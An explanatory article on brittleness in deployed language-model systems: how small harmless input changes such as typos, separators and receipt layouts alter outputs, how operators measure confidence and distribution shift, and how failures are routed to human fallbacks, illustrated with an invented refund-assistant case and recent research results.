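# Brittleness in deployed AI systems: detecting failures on unfamiliar inputs and routing them to fallbacks

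## Brittleness, unfamiliar inputs and fallbacks: the basic ideas

An artificial intelligence system is brittle if changing the input in a way that leaves the task the same can greatly change the output or change whether it is correct. For example, a brittle system may help a customer who types "received" but fail one who makes the same request and types "recieved". Operators cannot test every spelling, layout and phrasing before deploying a system to real users, so they also try to detect failures as they happen and send the affected inputs to a fallback. A fallback handles an input in place of the main model, and can be another model, a fixed rule, a safe stop or a person.

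Most of the recent research concerns large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a written prompt. Many now work as agents, which also take actions through other software. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the term "practical brittleness" to describe an agent failing because a database returns its columns differently.

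### What counts as the same task

The definition depends on telling when two inputs pose the same task. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) use a workable test in *Brittlebench*: a change preserves the task if the right answer stays the same and the input still contains everything needed to reach it. They added typos, stray spaces, padding characters and paraphrases to standard sets of test questions. A language model then checked samples of the results, and human experts checked the riskiest kinds of change. All the crucial information had survived in 99.8 percent of the cases they judged.

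Their brittleness score separates hard questions from unstable ones. Take two models that each face two questions, in ten wordings per question. One model gets the easy question right in all ten wordings and the hard one wrong in all ten. The other gets each question right in five wordings out of ten. Both have an accuracy of 50 percent, but the score is 0 for the steady model and 1 for the erratic one, because it measures the share of all variation in correctness that occurs within a single question:

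brittleness = (average variance within questions) / (total variance)

For some of the models that Romanou and colleagues tested, that share was as much as half. They ran each prompt once, so some of the variation may be random, and they treat the figure as an upper bound. An operator also can't simply find one good wording and require it. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found across four models that a given wording was rarely the best or the worst for every example. The pairing of wording and example accounted for 54 percent of the variability on average.

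A benign change is one that nobody made in order to cause failure, such as a typo, a paraphrase or a new date format. An attacker searches for an input that breaks the system and can search again once the operator blocks it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes fraudsters who keep the statistical profile of their transactions close to that of honest ones, so that monitors detect nothing unusual. When a shop redesigns its receipts, the same new layout keeps arriving undisguised, so the operator has a pattern to find. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends testing ordinary variation with paraphrases, formatting changes and timeouts, and using other tests for deliberate attempts to defeat controls.

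### A refund assistant and a new receipt

An invented case will serve as the running example. An online marketplace uses an assistant, built on a language model, to read refund requests with their receipts and approve or refuse each one. It handles 10,000 requests a day and gets 300 of them (3 percent) wrong. Then a partner shop changes its receipts to show the date the customer joined its loyalty scheme above the purchase date. Each date has a clear label, and a clerk would find the purchase date at once. The assistant has not seen this format before, and 200 requests a day now arrive in it. The assistant often mistakes the upper date for the purchase date, concludes that the purchase is years too old for a refund, and refuses. Suppose it gets 80 of the 200 wrong.

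The error rate for the whole day rises from 3 percent to about 3.7 percent, since the other 9,800 requests still produce 294 errors. Among the new receipts, it is 40 percent. These receipts form an input class, which is a group of inputs that share a describable feature such as language, length, topic or format. An overall average can hide a high error rate in one class.

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents in a similar setting, using simulated customer-service tasks that included issuing refunds. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common kind of violation across the models.

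### Three kinds of shift

The new receipts are a case of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs or conditions developers used to build a system and those it meets in use. Here x is an input, y is its right answer, and p is how often something occurs. Three things can change, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines them side by side. The last column below follows Solozobov.

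| What changes | Usual name and definition | In the refund example | Visible before true outcomes are known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Covariate shift: p(x) changes, p(y given x) stays | The partner's receipts take a new layout | Yes |
| The mix of right answers | Label shift, or prior probability shift: p(y) changes, p(x given y) stays | After a holiday more requests deserve approval, though valid and invalid ones each look as before | Partly |
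| The right answer to the same input | Concept shift: p(y given x) changes, p(x) stays | The partner cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14 without telling the marketplace | No |

The last column matters because operators often learn whether a decision was right late or never. Solozobov calls the wait between a decision and its known outcome a blind period. In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make. He injected artificial shifts into a public set of about 590,000 card transactions and simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. A monitor that combined several indirect signs detected the changed inputs in every window, but it missed the change in right answers whenever the inputs kept their old distribution. Any monitor that uses only inputs would miss it too, because by definition nothing in their distribution has changed. The shifts were artificial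 and came from one dataset, so the perfect detection rate for changed inputs is weak evidence about messier changes.

Inputs can also shift without causing failures. If the partner had changed only the logo on its receipts, the inputs would have shifted, but every decision might still have been correct. A detector that reacts to any shift will therefore raise false alarms.

An out-of-distribution input, or unfamiliar input, is a single input unlike those on which developers trained or tested the system. The idea is hard to apply to language models because their training text covers so much. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a model from scratch on synthetic stories with practically no typos and then introducing typos, which are sure to be new to it. Nobody can arrange that for a commercial model, so it is more useful for an operator to ask whether the tests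 the system passed before release included anything like the input. Pan and colleagues use the term "operational envelope" for the stated range of users, inputs and tools within which a claim of reliability holds. The new receipts fall outside the refund assistant's envelope, even if the underlying model read similar ones in training.

Models can also be brittle on familiar inputs. Paraphrasing a common question in plain English can change a model's answer, partly because the model relies on surface cues in the text.

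### Confidence, and two ways it can be good

Nobody can check 10,000 decisions a day by hand, so it would help to have a number for how far to trust each one. One such number is confidence, read as the chance that the answer is right. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) covers several ways to get it: operators can use the probabilities that the model assigns to its output, ask the model for a percentage, or repeat the request and see how much the answers agree.

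Calibration is how closely confidence matches the observed share of correct answers. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other, which can be illustrated with just ten refund decisions.

Suppose the assistant gets six of the ten answers right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. All ten answers fall into one bin, where the gap is 0.6 minus 0.6, so the error is zero and calibration is perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes this point with the same constant confidence.

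The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, counting a tie as half a win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The marketplace's six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, all tied because every answer has the same confidence, so AUROC is 0.5. No confidence threshold can separate the four errors from the right answers. If the marketplace sends every decision below 0.7 to its staff, all ten go, and if it lowers the threshold to 0.5, none do.

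Now suppose the six right answers score 0.95 and the four wrong ones 0.90. The right answer has the higher score in all 24 pairs, so AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.92 sends exactly the four errors to staff. Calibration is terrible, since answers marked 0.90 are never right. With each value in its own bin, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.90, or 0.39. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern, strong discrimination with poor calibration, in several families of models. Poor calibration is easier to repair than ten identical scores, which no rescaling can put in order. An operator who has some checked answers can rescale the scores to match the observed success rates, and AUROC stays the same if the rescaling keeps the scores in order.

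Calibration and discrimination do not always improve together. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents running on 15 models on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and had them rate their own confidence after each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service benchmark, but not on the benchmark for general assistance, such as web research, where some of the newest models did worse.

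Because of this shortfall, withholding doubtful answers also means withholding many correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that answers 25 percent of questions wrongly and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5 percent, the model would have to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the highest they found in published work on factual questions, it would still withhold about 28 percent. These figures are for factual recall without a search engine, and refund decisions may well be easier or harder to rank.

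### From failure back to normal service

The marketplace assistant has begun to refuse refunds that it should approve, and at first nobody knows. Two kinds of signal reveal the problem. On some of the new receipts, the assistant picks the purchase date on one run and the loyalty date on the next. Such disagreement among answers to the same input, or to versions of it with the same meaning, is called output inconsistency. On other receipts, the assistant picks the wrong date every time with high confidence, so its outputs don't reveal the error. But the customer remembers buying the kettle last week, and some customers complain.

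Uncertain answers and complaints turn up every day, so a handful of either proves little. The operator needs an alarm, a statistical signal that the rate of uncertain outputs, errors or complaints has risen above its normal range. The alarm doesn't identify what changed, so staff sort the recent uncertain answers and complaints by language, length, product and shop until one input class stands out, in this case one partner's receipts.

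They can now add a routing rule that sends every receipt in the new layout to the refund staff. Passing an input from the main model to a fallback is called escalation. Escalation can also follow abstention, in which the system declines to answer an input because its uncertainty is too high. The routing rule lowers coverage, the share of inputs that the assistant still answers itself, from 100 percent to 98 percent. Whether escalation is worthwhile depends on headroom, which is how much more often the fallback is right than the main model on escalated inputs. If the staff decide 95 percent of these cases correctly and the assistant would decide 60 percent correctly, headroom is 35 percentage points and the marketplace makes 70 fewer wrong decisions a day.

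Routing gives the marketplace time to repair the assistant, perhaps by adding an instruction or a small program that extracts the purchase date before the model reads the receipt. Pan and colleagues hold that after any change to a prompt, model or tool, operators must retest the affected parts, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply. So the marketplace runs the repaired assistant on old and new receipts while the staff still make the real decisions, compares its decisions with theirs, and removes the routing rule once they agree closely enough. It keeps the monitors running afterward.

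Engineers in older fields call this cycle a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), and Pan and colleagues apply it to AI. They also count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. A marketplace that scored its assistant only by how many requests it completed would count the same handoff as a failure.

### Three views on what to rely on

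People who work on the problem disagree about where an operator should put most of its trust.

Some expect larger scale, broader data and training on many wordings to remove most brittleness from the models themselves. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that modern models already cope with rewording better than earlier tests suggested, because rigid scoring had marked correct answers as wrong.

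Other detection methods look for signs of failure in the model's own outputs: low probabilities, stated doubt and answers that change when the question is repeated. Operators can compute these signals for every input without waiting for anyone to notice a mistake, and use them to decide when the system should abstain.

Others rely on reports from users, who use the system in circumstances that no tester thought of. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that individual reports reveal unknown problems and that grouping the reports over time gives an operator grounds to act.

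## Why a small harmless change can alter the output so much

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. At each step the model scores every token it could write next, turns the scores into probabilities and adds one token to the answer. It then repeats the process with the longer text. A harmless change to the input can disturb this process at several points. Researchers have observed some of these effects directly in experiments, while others are still only plausible.

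### Near-equal options

Suppose the refund assistant has read a receipt in the new layout and has so far written "The purchase date is". The token that begins the true purchase date has a score of 2.00, and the token that begins the loyalty date has 1.95. Leaving aside all other tokens, the probability of the true date is

e^2.00 / (e^2.00 + e^1.95) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.05) ≈ 0.51

and the probability of the loyalty date is 0.49. Only the difference between the scores matters. If an extra space in the customer's request moves that difference by 0.1, from 0.05 to −0.05, the loyalty date takes the lead. An assistant that always writes the top token now writes the wrong date, although the probabilities have moved by only about 2.5 percentage points. Had the true date led by 3.00, the same shift would have lowered its probability from 0.953 to 0.948 and the output would have stayed the same.

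Operators control how the model chooses each token with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token. At higher temperatures, it draws at random, and more likely tokens come up more often. At temperature 1, the assistant would write the true date 51 percent of the time without the extra space and 49 percent of the time with it, so the space would hardly matter. Either way, the answers would vary from run to run, and an operator who repeated the request a few times would probably notice.

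In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a model the same question under different hardware settings and recorded its two most likely words switching places. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent at a certain point and "have" had 43.91 percent. In another run, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64. The input was identical, so a tiny numerical shift was enough to change the word. The researchers also found that the top two tokens often have very close probabilities in models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

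Near ties alone can't explain a large drop in accuracy. When a choice is close to even, a random nudge should turn a wrong answer into a right one about as often as the reverse, so average accuracy should barely move. If a harmless change lowers accuracy by 20 points, something must be pushing many answers in the same direction.

### One token redirects the rest of the answer

Each token the model writes becomes part of the text it reads at the next step. Once the assistant has written the loyalty date, it can reason soundly from that date to refusing the refund, which is still the wrong decision.

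Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested for such turning points in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. They recorded one complete answer and replaced the token at each position, one at a time, with each likely alternative. They then had the model finish the answer many times from that point and compared the final answers. They called a token a forking token if the mix of final answers changed sharply there. Some forks come at obvious places, such as the year in an answer about the British head of state. If the answer begins by giving the year as 2021, it goes on to name Queen Elizabeth, and if it begins with 2024, it names King Charles. Other forks came at spaces and punctuation marks. On one question about an actress, the most likely outcome was the correct answer, Robin Tunney, until token 34, where nearly all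 the probability moved to Mia Sara.

The last tokens of an answer are nearly certain given everything before them. The assistant's final word "refuse" could have a probability close to 1 even though the decision depended on an almost even choice two sentences earlier.

Punctuation can have this effect because it commits the model to a sentence structure. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples from school maths problems. In one, a small model from Meta's openly available Llama family wrote "There are 4 friends" and then a comma, and left the birthday host out of its count. When the researchers weakened the model's general preference for common tokens, "invited" became more likely than the comma, and the model reached the right answer. They changed the model rather than the question, and they offer the three cases only as illustrations.

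Long answers contain more places where this can happen. If one token choice in 500 is so close that a small disturbance would reverse it, and these choices are independent, a five-token answer has a 1 percent chance of changing somewhere, and a 1,000-token answer has an 86 percent chance. Most such changes affect only the phrasing. The work on GPT-3.5 shows that a single token can redirect an answer, but it doesn't measure how often a typo or paraphrase in the input causes this.

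### Typos and spaces change what the model reads

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed list and replaces each one with a number. A common word such as "received" usually has its own token, while "recieved" may be split into three. In that case, swapping two letters changes the series of numbers the model receives and moves every later token along by two places. An extra space can have a similar effect, because many tokenisers store a word together with the space before it. Replacing a word with a synonym usually changes only one or two tokens.

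All this follows directly from how tokenisers work. Whether the answer changes is another matter, since models see plenty of typos in training and often cope with them. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to explain when a change to the input carries through to the output. A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, a vector, that represents the text so far. Call this vector h₀ for the original prompt and h₁ for a version with the same meaning. Liu and Chu treat the rest of the model as a function that turns the vector into the log probability of the right next token. For small changes, a function is roughly a straight line, so

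change in log probability ≈ gradient · (h₁ − h₀)

where the gradient is how steeply the log probability responds to each number in the vector. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then sets a ceiling:

|change in log probability| ≤ (length of the gradient) × (distance between h₀ and h₁)

If the gradient has length 0.02 and the distance is 5, the log probability can change by at most 0.1, which changes the probability by about 10% of its value. If the distance is 70, the log probability can change by up to 1.4, enough to multiply the probability by four. A model that mapped every version of a request to nearly the same vector would therefore be safe from such large changes.

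Liu and Chu trained an image classifier and found that, through most of its layers, its internal representations of pictures of the same kind moved closer together. Language models didn't do this with versions of the same prompt. Liu and Chu tested 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, on 500 examples from each of four multiple-choice datasets and one set of open-ended instructions. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between versions of the same prompt grew from almost nothing in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the ceiling on how much the output could change still rose.

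They also compared seven kinds of change by how far each one moved the vector.

| Change | What Liu and Chu did | How far it moved the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym, first half | Replaced one token early in the prompt template | More than a late synonym in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model |
| Synonym, second half | Replaced one token late in the template | More than an early synonym in the smaller Qwen and Llama models |
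| Slight misalignment | Changed a few tokens so that others moved slightly out of place | Less than strong misalignment |
| Strong misalignment | Changed the order of the tokens | More than slight misalignment; the two kinds together averaged more than synonyms |
| Typos | Added, dropped, swapped or replaced letters, using neighbouring keys | Most among typos, surface changes and paraphrases |
| Surface changes | Altered spaces, capitals or punctuation | Less than typos |
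| Paraphrase | Had another language model replace one to three words | Least among typos, surface changes and paraphrases |

The results don't give a single ranking of all seven, because typos, surface changes and paraphrases were compared on open-ended instructions, while the reordering and synonym results come from multiple-choice questions. Liu and Chu plausibly attribute the effect of typos to tokenisation, but they measured how far the vectors moved, not how many answers changed.

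Two results support Liu and Chu's theory. Within each model family, models with a higher average ceiling also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. When they forced the two versions of a prompt to have the same vector at one layer, the outputs became more alike. The method partly guarantees this second result, because two prompts with the same internal state have fewer remaining differences that could affect the output.

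A high ceiling also doesn't mean the change will be large. The straight-line approximation works for small distances, and Liu and Chu concede that it may introduce errors. Their comparison with the image classifier isn't quite fair either, because they scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. The figure of 70 for the language model must come from unscaled vectors, and some of that growth could reflect longer vectors in later layers.

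Liu and Chu also report that the prompt template explained more of the variation in token scores than the question did, in every model except the two smallest GPT-2s. But a template can change the scores a lot without deciding the answer, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the choice unchanged.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

The model could have learned the right rule and still made a mistake on a borderline input, but it may also have learned the wrong rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. One example is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them elsewhere, because it learned to use grass as a clue.

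D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, asked why ordinary testing doesn't expose such rules. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. The researchers trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The models had nearly the same test scores, but their results diverged on inputs such as blurred pictures or eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

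The refund assistant could have this problem. Suppose the purchase date was also the top date on every receipt used in its development. Reading the top date would then give the same answer on every test receipt as reading the date labelled as the purchase date, so the marketplace could not tell from test scores which rule the assistant follows. The partner's new layout is the first input on which the two rules give different answers. This would also explain the errors that the assistant repeats with high confidence, which near ties would not explain because they make answers vary.

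Geirhos, D'Amour and their colleagues wrote before today's chat models and drew many of their examples from systems with a single task. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, later tested for shortcuts in ten language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked the models questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and asked separately for the length of each river. When comparing the rivers directly, the models often didn't use the lengths they knew, and their answers were usually worse than the ones those lengths implied.

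To find out what the models used instead, Lehmann and colleagues built a balanced set of questions in which each clue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. The order of the two names had the strongest effect. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model preferred. Fame had a smaller effect, with accuracy 1.1 to 1.25 times as high when the better-known item was also the larger. For the smallest models, a simple formula based on surface clues predicted the choice better than the model's own figures did. Larger models relied more on what they knew, and all the models did so more when they wrote out their reasoning first.

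Swapping two names doesn't change the question, so a change in the answer is good evidence that shortcuts cause brittleness in language models, at least in moderate-sized ones that answer without written reasoning. Underspecification is harder to demonstrate in the largest commercial models, because the direct test is to train many copies and compare them, which would be enormously expensive.

### A single character between examples

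The discussion of near ties left open how a trivial change can push many answers the same way. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a case of this in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*. Prompts often contain a few worked examples before the actual question, with a separator between them. The researchers kept the questions and examples fixed and tried 30 separators, including a new line, a comma and a hash sign. They tested four open models on MMLU (a large set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects), ARC (science questions) and a set of common-sense questions. The scores below are percentages, rounded to whole numbers.

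| Model | Best MMLU score | Worst MMLU score | Gap on MMLU | Gap on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 (new line) | 34 (&) | 18 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65 (!) | 42 (#) | 23 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60 (!) | 31 (?) | 29 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 (!) | 64 (closing bracket) | 16 | 3 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o had the widest gap on MMLU, scoring 79 percent with "@" and 33 percent with "?". Larger models didn't reliably have smaller gaps. On the common-sense questions, the gap was 40 points for the larger Llama model and 29 for the smaller one.

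These gaps are between the best and worst of 30 separators, so they overstate the change an operator should expect from an ordinary edit. On MMLU, the standard deviation across separators was only about 4 to 6 points for the four open models, and GPT-4o averaged 69 percent, much closer to its best score than to its worst. The effect also depends heavily on the test, as the small gaps on ARC show. Some of the lost points may be correct answers that the automatic scorer rejected because of their form, a problem that Hua and colleagues raised about earlier tests.

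Su and colleagues looked for the cause in a simpler task, where the prompt lists key-value pairs and the model must return the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B scored from 0 to 95 percent depending on the separator. Models weigh earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The researchers estimated how much weight the right key received by removing parts of the input and measuring the effect. The key's attention score was 25 percent higher when the pairs were separated by a new line instead of a space. A poor separator may therefore make it harder for the model to tell where one example ends and the next begins, which would hurt many questions at once. This is a plausible explanation for the MMLU results too, but the attention measurements come from the lookup task.

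Adding one line that tells the model which separator the prompt uses raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on the common-sense questions from 30 to 58 percent, though gains on ARC were only 1.5 to 5 points. Training another small Llama model on text with randomly varied separators didn't help. Su and colleagues suspect this was because the training data contained no prompts with worked examples. In practice the operator, not the customer, chooses the separator, so an engineer who tidies up the refund assistant's prompt could cause this kind of failure without changing a word of the instructions.

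### Different answers to identical inputs

Even at temperature zero, a model often doesn't give the same output to the same input every time, because computers round numbers as they add them. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Rounding makes the order of addition matter. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, so adding the terms in a different order can change the scores' last digits.

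*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the changing order of addition to batch size, the number of requests a server handles together. The software splits up long sums differently for small and large batches, so a customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers, including Yuan and colleagues, instead attribute the changing order to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run these models, because a GPU works on many parts of a sum at once and may finish them in a different order each time. But when a GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data, the results match to the last digit.

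An AI developer sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are true. The engineers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 responses matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds with this change instead of 26.

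Hardware can also change the output. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, over 90 percent of one reasoning model's answers to a set of maths problems diverged at some point, compared with 2.2 percent with 32-bit numbers. The switch between "know" and "have" fits a rounding explanation well, because the difference between their scores changed by about 0.125, which is exactly one rounding step in BF16 for numbers between 16 and 32.

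Most of the divergence had little effect on overall accuracy. On that set of maths problems, the reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point across the 12 settings. On a competition exam, the standard deviation was 9 points, but the exam has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than 3 points. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), GPU drivers and software libraries can also alter the numbers. An operator who rents a model from another company may not know when any of these change.

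### Measuring the noise before blaming the wording

If a model's answer changes after a customer's typo, the typo may not be the cause. To find out, an operator has to know how often the answer changes when the input stays the same. The brittleness scores that Romanou and colleagues reported may include some of this variation.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, built this check into their experiment. They studied 25 language models acting as judges, which means that each model assessed a piece of text and returned a verdict or a rating. Every judge saw each item under two wordings of the instruction, and saw each wording twice. The effect of the wording is then

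(agreement between the two wordings) − (agreement between two runs of the same wording)

The subtraction reveals a difference between two judges that would otherwise look about equally brittle. When they rated how coherent a summary was, Llama 3 8B gave the same rating under both wordings 67 percent of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so 62 percent of the time. Llama always gave the same rating when a prompt was repeated, so the wording caused all of its disagreement. DeepSeek gave the same rating on a repeated prompt only 67 percent of the time, which leaves about 5 percentage points of disagreement that the wording could explain, too few to distinguish from zero.

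Even so, DeepSeek may not be robust to wording. When a judge's verdicts are already inconsistent on a third of items, a change in wording can't lower agreement much further, so noise can hide brittleness as well as imitate it. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results from a judge whose self-agreement is below 90 percent. They adopted this rule after a discarded pilot, in which one wrong setting lowered self-agreement to 86 percent and hid the whole effect.

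Among the results steady enough to interpret, rewording the instructions lowered agreement by 18 points on the summary ratings and by about 6 on judging whether a statement was true. Agreement fell less on two tasks where the judge chose between texts. Once the researchers allowed for similarities among models from the same company, they could no longer be confident that these smaller drops exceeded their threshold of 2 points. No independent reviewer checked that the paired instructions asked for the same thing, so subtle differences in meaning may account for part of the effect.

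Repeated runs take time and money, but some researchers now treat them as routine. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of how models summarise customer feedback, planned to run Claude Opus 4.8 ten times on each combination of system, prompt and question before choosing a prompt.

A model can be brittle even if it answers a repeated prompt consistently. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models asked to pick the top 20 genes from a fixed table. Some gave nearly the same list each time a prompt was repeated, but a similar prompt could produce a list with almost no genes in common with the first. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some difference between the lists may have been justified. It would still be wise to test the refund assistant on reworded requests as well as repeated ones.

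## The view that better models will outgrow brittleness

Some researchers and operators treat brittleness as a symptom of weak models. If they are right, operators who wait for better models will need less detection and fewer fallbacks. The argument holds for a perfect model, which would answer misspelled requests correctly along with all the others. Accuracy also limits how often an imperfect model can fail because of brittleness. If an assistant answers 99 percent of requests correctly across all the ways customers phrase them, at most 1 percent can fail because of wording.

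There are also grounds to expect progress. Lehmann and colleagues found that larger models rely less on surface clues and that written reasoning helps models of every size. In tests of AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues found that robustness generally improved with model size. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were generally more reliable than others.

Size alone has not always made models less brittle. Sadrieh cites an older result for Meta's Llama 2 chat models, released in July 2023. The 70-billion-parameter version performed better on average than the 7-billion-parameter version, but its standard deviation across prompts was slightly higher, at 0.156 compared with 0.133. Those who expect models to outgrow brittleness are therefore also counting on developers to train against it.

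### Training a model to ignore wording

The obvious method is to train a model on several phrasings of each question. For each phrasing, the training software computes a gradient, which is one number per parameter giving the direction and size of the change that would make the right answer more likely. Ordinary training averages these gradients at each step.

In a master's thesis submitted in July 2026, Sadrieh found that the phrasings often conflict. For 57 percent of the trainable parameters, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions, and averaging reduced the gradient's size by about a fifth. The 57 percent figure exaggerates the conflict, since it includes parameters where only one phrasing pushed against the rest, and the gradients as a whole pointed in fairly similar directions.

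Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES resolves these conflicts one parameter at a time. Suppose four phrasings give a parameter the values +0.6, +0.4, +0.1 and −0.5. Their ordinary average is +0.15. Prompt-TIES sets the smallest values in each phrasing's gradient to zero, which in this example removes the +0.1. The remaining values add up to +0.5, so the method takes the positive direction and averages only the positive values, 0.6 and 0.4. The parameter moves by 0.5, more than three times as far as the ordinary average would move it. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards values at random instead of the smallest ones and scales up the rest to compensate.

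On models in which Sadrieh retrained all the parameters, the two methods nearly halved the variance in correctness across wordings of the same example, with little loss of accuracy. A question that a model gets right in half its wordings has a variance of 0.25. If the variance is half that, 0.125, the model gets the question right in either about 85 percent or about 15 percent of its wordings. The small loss of accuracy matters because a model can also become more consistent by being wrong more often.

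Other training methods did less for robustness. Adding phrasings alone raised accuracy the most but didn't reliably reduce the variance. Penalising a model for giving different outputs to different phrasings, or making its internal representations of them more similar, didn't reliably reduce it either. Sadrieh attributed the failure of these last two methods to gains that didn't carry over from the training data to the test data, which is a bad sign for unfamiliar inputs.

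The results show that developers can train for invariance, at least in the four models from two families that Sadrieh tested, including Qwen3-8B from April 2025. Operators who rent a model usually can't retrain it this way, and training takes extra memory to hold a separate gradient for each phrasing. The method also needs examples of the variation in advance. The marketplace could have trained its refund assistant on many phrasings of a refund request, but not on the partner's new receipt before the partner designed it.

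### Correct answers that a scoring program rejects

Hua and colleagues blame rigid scoring for much of the brittleness in earlier tests. A scoring program may look for the letter of the chosen option in a fixed place. Suppose a model replies "B" to a tidy prompt, but replies "The refund window is 30 days", the text of option B, when the same question has stray quotation marks around it. A person would accept both replies, but the program rejects the second.

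Scoring that requires the option letter can make a change in wording appear to have a large effect. Suppose a model chooses the right option 80 percent of the time under both wordings, but under one wording it omits the letter in a tenth of its correct replies. Its score falls from 80 to 72 percent although none of its choices changed.

The argument is a good reason to distrust a drop in a benchmark score, but operators still have to deal with the failures. If the marketplace's payment software reads "approve" or "refuse" from a fixed field, a correct decision in the wrong form still leaves the customer without a refund. Such failures are easy to fix, since an engineer can write a program that accepts more formats or ask the model again.

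### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues designed Brittlebench partly to test the assumption that scale removes brittleness. They used six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, GPQA (graduate-level science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (maths word problems) and LogiQA (logic). They made 15 kinds of change, in four groups:

- **Word-level changes:** typos, missing function words such as "of", spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words and split words.
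- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or new lines at each end of the text.
- **Added text:** a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrases:** new vocabulary, new sentence structure or free rewording, all written by GPT-4o.

For each group, the table gives the drop in accuracy from the most damaging change, in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples.

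| Model | Released | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Aug 2025 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | Apr 2025 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | Apr 2025 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | Apr 2025 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dec 2024 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
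| Llama-3.1-70B | Jul 2024 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

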